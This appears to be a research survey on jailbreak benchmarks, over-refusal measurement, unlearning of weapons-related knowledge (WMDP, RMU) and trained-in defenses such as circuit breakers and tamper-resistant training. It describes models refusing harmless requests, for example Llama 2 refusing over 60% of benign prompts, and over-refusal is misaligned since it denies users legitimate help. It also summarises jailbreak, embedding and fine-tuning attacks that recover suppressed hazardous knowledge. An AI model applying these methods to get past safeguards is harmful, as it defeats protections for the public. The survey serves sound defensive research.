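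The scores seem to be inflated partly because jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested this in two settings where refusals would not affect the results. They applied 37 jailbreaks to requests for Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its refusals, and to 171 harmless MMLU questions for GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of the answers. GPT-4o was still vulnerable, and an attacker who tried all 37 jailbreaks and kept the best reply to each request would have scored 0.95 against it.

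| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 510 | 100 | 313 |
| Matching harmless requests | None | 100 | None |
| Judge | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 70B with instructions | GPT-4o-mini with a rubric, or a fine-tuned Gemma 2B |
| Result for one reply | Success or failure | Success or failure | 0 to 1 |
| Full credit for | A clear attempt | A harmful reply that fulfills the request | A specific and convincing answer |

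HarmBench's rule suits a developer checking whether a safeguard held, because a model that tries to answer a harmful request and fails today may succeed after an upgrade. However, the rule can count a jailbreak as a complete success even if it ruins the model's answers. StrongREJECT's rule suits estimates of the harm an attacker could do now, but a model can score as safer under it just because it knows less.

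### Refusing too much

A chatbot that declines every message has an attack success rate of zero on all three tests. Researchers therefore began to measure over-refusal as well. *OR-Bench* (2024) defines it as refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible. Its examples include a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods.

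JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, a request for a plan to run a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that misused donations. Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests and Llama 2 refused more than 60%, so Llama 2's strong results against most attacks came partly from a general reluctance to discuss sensitive subjects. Because the harmless requests were deliberately written to resemble harmful ones, this rate is a poor guide to how often Llama 2 would refuse an ordinary user. Chao and colleagues meant the test as a quick check and planned to flag any defense that refused more than 90% of the harmless requests, which is a very lenient limit.

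Strengthening a model's refusals tends to make it refuse harmless requests too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, a request that sounds alarming but is only about stopping a program.

Over-refusal scores also depend on the choice of questions. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs from an Unveiling Perspective* (2025) selected harmless prompts close to the boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses. Llama 2 models that refused few prompts from a broad pool built with OR-Bench's method refused far more of the selected prompts. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate differed less between the two sets.

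### Criticism and use in 2025 and 2026

All three teams criticized the older sets of requests. HarmBench counted only 58 distinct behaviors in AdvBench, and Souly and colleagues found that 24 of its 520 released requests asked for bomb-making instructions. An attack that works on one such request will probably work on the rest, so duplicates make a result look better supported than it is.

The newer sets are cleaner but small. Souly and colleagues calculated that 313 requests fix an average score to within about 0.05, with 90% confidence in the worst case:

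$$1.64 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{313}} \approx 0.046$$

The same formula gives 0.08 for JailbreakBench's 100 behaviors, so the benchmark can't reliably distinguish two attacks that differ by a few points. CAIS's own guide had recommended a few thousand examples.

The choice of subjects is also open to dispute. *LJ-Bench* (2026) starts from criminal law instead of company policies and reports that every earlier benchmark missed several kinds of crime. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that HarmBench's mixture of four companies' rules can conflict with other classifications of hazards, especially for requests about cybersecurity or weapons that have both good and bad uses. HarmBench was meant to exclude such requests, but people disagree about which ones qualify.

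Judges have caused more trouble. *SoK* (2025) reran HarmBench's judge on saved replies to an attack that disguises the request. The share it counted as harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points, depending on whether the judge received the original request or the disguised one. HarmBench's own procedure uses the original, but a researcher who borrows only the judge can easily use the disguised one. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran six evaluation methods on the same language model, and their agreement with people still varied substantially. StrongREJECT and JADES, a newer method that splits a request into smaller criteria, did best. JailbreakBench's method, which asks for a single verdict, did worse.

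Researchers still mix parts of these benchmarks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of defenses, considered AdvBench, JailbreakBench's dataset and HarmBench, then compared four judges with human labels. It adopted HarmBench's judge, which agreed with the human labels on 82% of replies in one setting and 90% in the other. Testing the judge on the study's own replies was sensible because its accuracy had varied so much between datasets. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as especially useful for repeated rounds of safety training because it combines attacks, a scoring method and a defense.

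MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has also worked on standardization. Its test, described in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), measures the difference between a system's behavior with and without an attack, called the Resilience Gap. This separates the effect of the jailbreak from failures that would have happened anyway, such as GPT-4's compliance with half of HarmBench's plain contextual requests. Version 1.0, released in October 2026, also standardizes how testers run the models, grade the replies and report the results, because these choices could change a score even if the attacks stayed the same.

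## Removing hazardous knowledge from models, from March 2024

Refusal training teaches a chatbot to withhold knowledge but doesn't remove it, so an attacker who gets past the refusal also gets the knowledge. In 2021, Hendrycks and his co-authors had asked for ways to make models forget dangerous abilities. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test of such forgetting and a method that did well on it. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The team, which included Zou, Mazeika and Hendrycks, came from CAIS, Berkeley, MIT, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the data company Scale AI and about a dozen other institutions.

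### A public stand-in for private tests

AI companies and government institutes were already testing models for dangerous abilities in early 2024. Li and colleagues objected that these tests were private, so outside researchers could not use them to compare ways of making models safer. They also objected that the tests covered only a few specific routes to harm, such as whether a model could help build a biological weapon from start to finish, and that a low score on one route gave little information about the others.

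A public test of weapons knowledge could itself teach that knowledge, so Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest level is knowledge a model should keep, such as textbook biology and general computer science. The highest is knowledge that would directly serve an attack, such as instructions for making a pathogen. WMDP's questions cover only the middle level, which includes expert virology and research into software vulnerabilities. The topics were chosen because they are precursors, neighbors or components of the most dangerous knowledge. For example, a model with little knowledge of the components of a cyberweapon is less able to help build one.

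The questions have four options each, like those of MMLU. Academics and consultants in each field first worked out how an attacker might use a language model at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions the attacker might need to answer. They favored knowledge that mainly helps attackers, because removing defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures would hurt legitimate users. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

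The team then dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and had two more specialists judge every biology and chemistry question. It also checked the set against US export controls with help from outside lawyers. It removed 122 biology questions with sensitive content and kept them private.

The Center for AI Safety still says on its research page that WMDP has 4,157 questions and calls the accompanying method CUT, but both details are out of date. The conference version that Li and colleagues published in July 2024 has 3,668 questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry) and replaces CUT with a simpler method, RMU.

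According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They also used the 122 private questions, which are more sensitive, to check whether the public ones are a fair substitute. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chatbot, had similar accuracy on the private and public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions do track the sensitive ones, at least for this model. But both sets are multiple-choice questions from the same project, so the comparison can't show that either one tracks the ability to make a weapon.

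Some biosecurity specialists object that equipment and materials are harder for an attacker to get than knowledge. Li and colleagues replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce these obstacles, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. This is plausible, but it concerns the future of laboratories, and WMDP has no data on it.

### How RMU works

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) fine-tunes a model on two sets of text. The forget set covers the hazardous subject. For biology it consists of research papers, including those the team used to write the WMDP questions, and for cybersecurity it consists of passages about hacking from GitHub. The retain set is ordinary text from Wikipedia. The model does not train on the WMDP questions themselves, because the aim is to remove knowledge of a whole subject using a limited sample of it.

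The method works on the model's representations at one chosen layer. At the start, the program draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length one and keeps it fixed. The forget loss is small when every token of hazardous text has a representation close to a point far out along that direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\big\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\big\rVert_2^2\right]$$

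Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the representation of token *t* in the model during training, $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the hazardous text $x_f$, and *c* sets how far out the target lies. The retain loss compares the model with a frozen copy of the original on ordinary text $x_r$, which has $L_r$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\big\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\big\rVert_2^2\right]$$

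Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ is a weight.

Suppose, with invented values, that each representation has two entries, $\mathbf{u}$ is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, so the target is (6, 8). Let $\alpha$ be 1,200, the value the team used for Zephyr-7B. A hazardous token starts at (1, 2), and its squared distance from the target is 25 + 36 = 61. An ordinary token starts at (2, 1), the same as in the frozen copy, so it adds nothing to the loss and the total is 61.

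If a training step moves the hazardous token to (3, 4), the forget loss falls to 25. But if the same step moves the ordinary token to (2.1, 0.8), the retain loss becomes 0.05, or 60 after weighting, and the total rises to 85. To lower the total, a step must move hazardous text a long way and leave ordinary text almost where it was.

Later layers can't process the oversized representations well, so the model can no longer answer questions on the subject properly. The older method, CUT, had pushed hazardous text in a direction meant to resemble the thinking of a novice, an idea taken from the group's work on representation engineering. When Li and colleagues tested the parts of CUT separately, they found that a random direction worked equally well and that the effect came from the size of the push. The success of a method based on representations is thus weak evidence that its directions mean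 what their names suggest.

RMU computes its loss at one layer and updates only the weights of that layer and the two before it. This saves memory and makes the method practical for large models.

### Scores before and after

The team applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, because it was unsure whether the benefit of removing chemical knowledge would outweigh the harm to the model's general ability. In the table, guessing would score 25% on WMDP and MMLU, and MT-Bench scores are out of ten. LLMU, SCRUB and SSD are earlier unlearning methods.

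| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B | LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B | SCRUB | 43.8% | 39.3% | 51.2% | 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B | SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 40.7% | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | None | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% | 7.65 |
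| Yi-34B | RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | None | 74.8% | 52.0% | 68.2% | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | RMU | 34.0% | 30.8% | 67.1% | 8.17 |

The older methods badly damaged the models' general ability and still left much of the hazardous knowledge. SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers, and SCRUB is known to do poorly without most of the relevant training data, so they were not strong baselines.

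Li and colleagues called the RMU scores on biology nearly random. With 1,273 questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is about 1.2 points, so Zephyr's 31.2% is some five standard errors above chance. As a rough guide, if a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that reckoning, Zephyr went from knowing about 52% of the biology answers to about 8%, and Mixtral from 66% to 12%. (A model that favors one letter could also score slightly above 25% if the right answers are spread unevenly.)

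The small drop in the overall MMLU score hides larger losses in subjects close to the removed ones.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 67.0% |
| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

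After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr and Yi did about as well as guessing on introductory virology, which nurses and medical students need. The team had collected harmless biology and computing texts to preserve such knowledge, but RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because training on similar text retaught the model what had been removed. Li and colleagues suggested that companies give ordinary users the unlearned model and reserve the full one for approved people, such as virologists and security professionals. A company would then have to verify the identity and intentions of customers who want the full model.

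### Removed or hidden

In 2021, Hendrycks and his co-authors warned that a model might appear to lack an ability it was only concealing. Lynch, Guo and colleagues made a similar point about unlearning in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), which appeared about a week before WMDP. They found that researchers had done little comprehensive testing of unlearning, and called for methods that remove knowledge more deeply.

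Li and colleagues themselves tried two ways to recover what RMU had suppressed. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right answers from the unlearned models' representations at every layer, but the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran GCG, the 2023 suffix attack, against Yi-34B on one reworded question from each of the two subjects. The attack got past the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps. On the unlearned model, it still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on an A100 processor. However, two questions are a very small sample, and GCG had not been adapted to RMU.

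In their last test, the researchers fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on the hacking texts, and its cybersecurity score came back. They wrote that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They considered fine-tuning outside the scope of the defense, because a company that keeps its weights secret can always run the unlearning last, just before deployment. This doesn't protect open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it afterward.

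Within eight months, three other studies concluded that the knowledge had mostly survived unlearning. In September 2024, Łucki and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked unlearned models with full access to their internals. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that one of their attacks brought a model's WMDP biology score back to 64.7%, against 64.4% before unlearning, without changing any weights. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than refusal training and that both mainly hide knowledge. According to *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), they also found that a little fine-tuning on unrelated material nearly undid the unlearning, so a customer could restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

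A recovered score doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge was there all along, because an attack that involves training may teach it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built datasets and a testing framework to measure how much knowledge a method had only hidden. They tested RMU, training on false facts, and gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the chosen text worse. For knowledge from pretraining, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after every method, provided that unlearning had largely preserved the model's other abilities. At that rate, a model that scored 64% before unlearning and 31% after it would return to at least 56%. A developer who accepts more damage to the model's other abilities may remove more knowledge.

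Deeb and Roger also distinguished knowledge a model learned in pretraining from facts researchers had recently added by fine-tuning. Some unlearning evaluations use the added facts because they are easy to control, but a developer worried about weapons needs to remove knowledge learned in pretraining.

Most of the attacks by Łucki and colleagues required the model's weights, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (November 2024) therefore tested what such users could do, and found that altered prompts or fine-tuning on harmless data brought back unlearned abilities.

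These results are unsurprising given RMU's objective. The loss rewards a model for producing useless representations when it receives hazardous text, but not for erasing facts stored in other layers. The easiest solution is probably to recognize the subject and then disrupt the representations. Dang and colleagues, whose work the 2026 survey summarizes, found that unlearned models treat words from the forget set much like backdoor triggers. When such a word appears in a harmless question, the answer gets worse. Unlearning had accidentally introduced the kind of planted behavior that the CAIS competitions had asked entrants to find.

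Supporters of unlearning can reply that partial removal still makes an attacker's work harder. Li and colleagues never presented unlearning as sufficient, and they listed it alongside controlled access and the screening of DNA orders. The reply is strongest for closed models, whose weights an attacker can't touch. If the company also filters messages and unlearns after every fine-tuning job, the remaining ways to recover the knowledge are slow. The reply is much weaker for open-weight models, because one skilled person can restore the knowledge and post the restored model online for anyone to use. And if Łucki and colleagues are right that unlearning is about as easy to undo as refusal training, it adds little difficulty for attackers beyond what developers already impose.

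Later researchers have tried to make the removal harder to undo. Fan and colleagues, also in the 2026 survey, framed unlearning as a min-max problem, like adversarial training for images, and linked its robustness to an existing training technique that seeks solutions little affected by small changes in the weights. In August 2024, CAIS researchers published tamper-resistant training, which has a related aim.

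### Never teaching it, or copying without it

A developer can also keep hazardous text out of the pretraining data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside had recommended this for biology in 2023. Li and colleagues were skeptical because users could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning and because people who only use a model cannot control its pretraining.

Two studies in 2025 seemed to strengthen the case for filtering training data. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data, and Anthropic ran a similar study. According to CAIS's ML Safety Newsletter, both used WMDP to measure the result. O'Brien and colleagues filtered in two steps, starting with a blocklist. Their models maintained the same average score on four general tests, including MMLU, and were much less vulnerable to fine-tuning meant to bring out harmful knowledge.

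Fine-tuning can recover hazardous knowledge that remains in an unlearned model, and unrelated training data is sometimes enough. If the hazardous material was filtered out before training, the model has no such knowledge to recover, so an attacker must find good texts on the subject and train the model on them. This makes filtering attractive for open-weight models, where unlearning works worst. O'Brien and colleagues measured WMDP scores throughout their attacks, so their evidence on this point is better than Anthropic's, which comes from tests run directly after training.

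Filtering has limits too. The results come from small models, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from related science left in the training data. Filtering also can't fix a model that has already been trained. According to the newsletter, it doesn't help when an attacker supplies the harmful material during use, for example by pasting in a document. O'Brien and colleagues got the best results by combining filtering with safety methods applied after pretraining.

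Distillation after unlearning is a compromise between unlearning alone and filtering the pretraining data. In distillation, a developer trains a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the developer first unlearns the teacher, its answers on the hazardous subject are useless. The student learns from those answers and has no access to whatever the teacher's inner layers still store, so knowledge that was only hidden in the teacher should be missing from the student. The developer can start from a finished model and doesn't have to sort all of its pretraining data.

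The method requires training a second network, which for a large model may take nearly as much computing power as pretraining. If the teacher's outputs reveal some of the hazardous knowledge during distillation, the student will learn it. The student will also lack any knowledge that the unlearning damaged by mistake, such as introductory virology.

### WMDP as a measuring tool in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues intended WMDP for two purposes, to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to compare methods of removing it. It has remained more useful for the second. GPT-4, a model from 2023, already scored 82.2% on the biology questions, 55.3% on cybersecurity and 64.7% on chemistry. By early 2025, MMLU, which has the same format, had become too easy for leading models. The biology part of WMDP therefore probably has little room left to separate the strongest models. A high score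 never implied danger anyway, so it would be of little help to a developer trying to judge whether a new model is dangerous. Several members of the WMDP team, including Nathaniel Li and Hendrycks, later helped write a separate test of virology skills, which appeared in April 2025.

Even when a benchmark has a ceiling, researchers can still compare the same model before and after unlearning, or test small models trained on filtered data, as Anthropic and O'Brien and colleagues did. Much unlearning research also uses small models, which score far below the ceiling. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) introduces a method called UUE and tests it on Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B. On both, UUE brought WMDP scores lower than RMU did and kept MMLU scores slightly higher. But these scores come from asking the model questions directly, and RMU had also done well on such tests until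 other researchers tried hard to recover the knowledge.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for evaluating unlearning and applies it to RMU and four newer methods on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. Besides the usual WMDP and MMLU scores, it reports the highest WMDP accuracy that any of several varied jailbreaks achieves. If five jailbreaks produced accuracies of 28, 30, 33, 41 and 55% (invented numbers), it would report 55% rather than the 37% average. It also adds "boundary" questions to measure how much knowledge the model retains, because a general test like MMLU can miss losses as large as those RMU caused in virology.

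## Defenses trained into the model's internals, from mid-2024

R2D2, the adversarial training method released with HarmBench, mostly stopped attacks resembling the one it had trained against. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this weakness by training on harmful answers instead of attacks. They reasoned that a model has to pass through similar internal states to write a harmful answer, however the attacker asks for it. Training that makes those states useless would therefore keep the model from finishing the answer.

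The team, which included Hendrycks, came from CAIS, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI. In the terms of the 2022 risk analysis, they aimed to remove the hazard itself, whereas input filters reduce exposure and adversarial training fixes particular vulnerabilities. A chatbot writes one token at a time, so an attacker has to keep control for the whole reply, and the defense has another chance to interrupt it at every token.

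### Rerouting harmful representations

The main version of circuit breaking, Representation Rerouting (RR), trains small matrices attached to a frozen model, as the group's LoRRA method had done in 2023. It uses a circuit breaker set, which contains harmful text, and a retain set, which contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that overcautious models tend to refuse.

Llama 3 already had refusal training, so the team deleted users' requests from some of the harmful examples and kept only the replies. This let training reach the internal states that appear after refusal has failed. The team also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing.

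For a harmful text $x_s$, let $R_{\text{orig}}$ be its representation in the original model and $R_{\text{cb}}$ its representation in the model with circuit breakers. The rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{R_{\text{orig}}(x_s)\cdot R_{\text{cb}}(x_s)}{\lVert R_{\text{orig}}(x_s)\rVert_2\,\lVert R_{\text{cb}}(x_s)\rVert_2}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so training stops pushing once the representations are at right angles. For a text $x_r$ from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two representations:

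$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert R_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - R_{\text{cb}}(x_r)\rVert_2$$

Training minimizes $c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r$. At step *t* of *T*, the weights are $c_s = \alpha(1 - t/2T)$ and $c_r = \alpha t/2T$, so training starts with only the rerouting loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ and ends with both losses weighted equally.

Suppose, with invented values, that a harmful token's representation is (3, 4) in the original model and (4, 3) in the new one, giving a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. An ordinary token's representation has moved from (2, 1) to (2.3, 1.4), a distance of 0.5. Halfway through training with $\alpha = 10$, the weights are 7.5 on the similarity and 2.5 on the distance, so the total loss is 7.2 + 1.25 = 8.45. If the harmful token's representation then becomes (4, −3), its loss falls to zero and the total falls to 1.25.

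Unlike the unlearning method RMU, RR doesn't require choosing how far out to place a target point, because it only has to move the model's representations of harmful text away from their original direction.

### Reported results

The team tested RR on two open-weight chatbots with HarmBench's requests and judge. The table gives attack success rates. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the chatbot's reply. In an embedding attack, the attacker optimizes the numbers that represent the input tokens, without requiring them to match real tokens.

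| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, RR | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3, RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

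The average attack success rate fell by 87% for Mistral and 90% for Llama 3. R2D2 did better than RR only against GCG, which it had been trained against, and against requests translated into other languages. The MT-Bench conversation score fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama 3.

These capability scores did not measure refusals of harmless requests. On a sample of real conversations, Llama 3's rate of such refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. Zou and colleagues also combined RR with other representation methods in a model called Cygnet, and reported that harmful output fell by about two orders of magnitude. Cygnet's average attack success rate was 0.8%, against 38.1% for the original Llama 3, which is a reduction by a factor of about 48.

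The protection depended on which harms the training data covered. When the team trained on a single category of harm, the model resisted requests in that category well and requests in distant categories less well. Training on cybercrime alone gave less protection against other harms than training on a broad category such as illegal activities. Developers who use circuit breakers therefore have to foresee the kinds of harmful output, though not every attack.

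For images, the team attacked a version of Mistral that accepts pictures, using projected gradient descent with pixel changes up to four times as large as the usual bound for classifiers. On 133 harmful requests, RR reduced compliance by 84%, and scores on two tests of image ability stayed within 0.5% of the originals. The team acknowledged that this doesn't solve the older problem of robust image classification, because an attacker who only wants a wrong label needs no harmful text, so a circuit breaker has nothing to interrupt.

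To test agents, the team wrote 100 requests that a model could fulfill only by taking a harmful action through software, such as sending messages as part of a fraud. When the team forced Llama 3 to begin its reply with the relevant software command, RR cut compliance by 83 to 84% compared with the baselines, and the model kept its score on an ordinary test of software use. All these tests covered only single exchanges.

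Zou and colleagues also tried reading representations instead of changing them. A small classifier monitored the activations as the model wrote and stopped the reply if it detected harm. Across five tests with Mistral, attacks succeeded on average 14.3% of the time against the best classifier and 11.2% against RR, with similar rates of over-refusal. The comparison gave the classifier an advantage, because the attackers didn't know about it and did nothing to evade it.

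### The embedding attack, repeated

Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, questioned the reported embedding attack success rates of 15.7% and 9.6%. The low rates suggested to them that the attack had been weak. An attacker who can change the embeddings without limit can search a smooth space, like an image attacker without a norm bound, and such attacks on image classifiers should always succeed.

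Two small changes to the attack raised the rates to 57.2% for Mistral and 51.7% for Llama 3, and a third raised both to 100%. The last increase came partly from a change in counting, since the attacker got 20 replies to each request and needed only one to be harmful. That is still the right measure for someone attacking a model on their own computer, who can try as often as they like. Schwinn and Geisler had not tuned the attack's settings. They also checked a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand and found more missed successes than wrongly counted ones.

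Schwinn and Geisler disproved the claim that circuit breakers are robust to embedding attacks, but the same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, including Llama 2. Users can't carry out this attack through a company's chat interface, so it matters mainly for open-weight models. Schwinn and Geisler did not repeat the text attacks or dispute the capability scores, but they reported that other testers were already getting past circuit breakers with handwritten jailbreaks.

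### Training against a simulated fine-tuner

A few steps of fine-tuning are enough to remove ordinary refusal training from an open-weight model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to make a safeguard that survives such fine-tuning. Hendrycks and Mazeika supervised the work, and several inventors of circuit breakers contributed. The method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and then trains the model against simulated attackers.

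The defender looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights an attacker ends up with after starting from $\theta$ and fine-tuning. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the model is still safe at that point. The retain loss keeps the model's predictions and representations of ordinary text close to what they were, and the two $\lambda$ values are weights. The objective is nested because each attack is itself a training run inside the defender's training run:

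1. Draw simulated attacks from a set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ and run each for 64 fine-tuning steps on a copy of the model.
2. Compute the tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copies.
3. Change the original weights so that the same attacks would end in a higher state of safety, without raising the retain loss much.
4. Start again from the new weights, 750 times in all for hazardous knowledge.

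Computing exactly how the starting weights affect the outcome of 64 training steps may not be feasible. The program instead takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

Like adversarial training for images, TAR nests an attacker's optimization inside the defender's, but the attacker changes the weights instead of the pixels. The attacker's loss is not simply the reverse of the defender's. For the defender's loss on hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used negative entropy, which is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly. With only four possible next words, a model that gives each 25% has a loss of −1.39. If an attack brings it to 97% on one word and 1% on each of the others, the loss rises to −0.17. TAR has to produce the even spread after the attack, whereas ordinary unlearning only has to produce it before.

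Earlier work had trained the defender to maximize the attacker's loss. When the team tried this, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply during the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker then quickly recovered. When the team used the entropy loss instead, the simulated attacker failed at every step.

The team tested the finished models against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, usually of 500 steps, and reported the average. In the table, the hazardous score is accuracy on the matching part of WMDP, and general accuracy is accuracy on MMLU, excluding closely related subjects. Random guessing gives 25% on both.

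| Subject | Method | General accuracy | Hazardous score before attacks | Hazardous score after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
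| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR lowered general accuracy by an average of 10.6 points, far more than RMU did. The team acknowledged that it was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common method that trains only a small number of added weights.

Results for refusals were weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model (the paper's text gives 61.7%) and 72.5% on ordinary Llama 3. They succeeded most often with circuit breakers, at 84.8%, so that defense gave no protection against fine-tuning, whatever it adds against prompts. The TAR model's MT-Bench score was 6.3, against 8.1 for Llama 3.

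### What the second re-evaluation found

A Princeton and Google team that included Carlini tested an earlier release of TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024). The TAR paper had claimed resistance to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. The team also tested RepNoise, another group's method for pushing harmful representations toward noise.

They began by repeating three of TAR's original attacks on biology knowledge five times each, shuffling the training data differently each time. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed and one partly succeeded. Those figures fell within the range of the new runs, so the original measurements were sound. But the best run of each attack brought the WMDP score above 60%, close to the level before unlearning, so an attacker who fails the first time may succeed by running the same attack again.

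The reported average also didn't show the method's worst failures. TAR's inventors had found that parameter-efficient fine-tuning largely defeated it, but only 2 of the 28 attacks in the average used this kind of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues argued that a security claim should rest on the worst case.

Fine-tuning on the retain set, ordinary text that should have taught the model nothing about weapons, also restored most of the biology score. RepNoise's designers had reported that a model trained with it still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely undid the defense. Both methods had evidently hidden the information instead of removing it. With the first released TAR model, testers could recover information even without fine-tuning. It scored above 45% on WMDP, instead of about 25%, when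 they put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the full answers.

TAR's developers found that biology texts had contaminated the retain set and released a corrected model without this weakness. It was also more likely to produce nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues then measured abilities that the original evaluation had not covered.

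| Test | Llama 3 8B | With corrected TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
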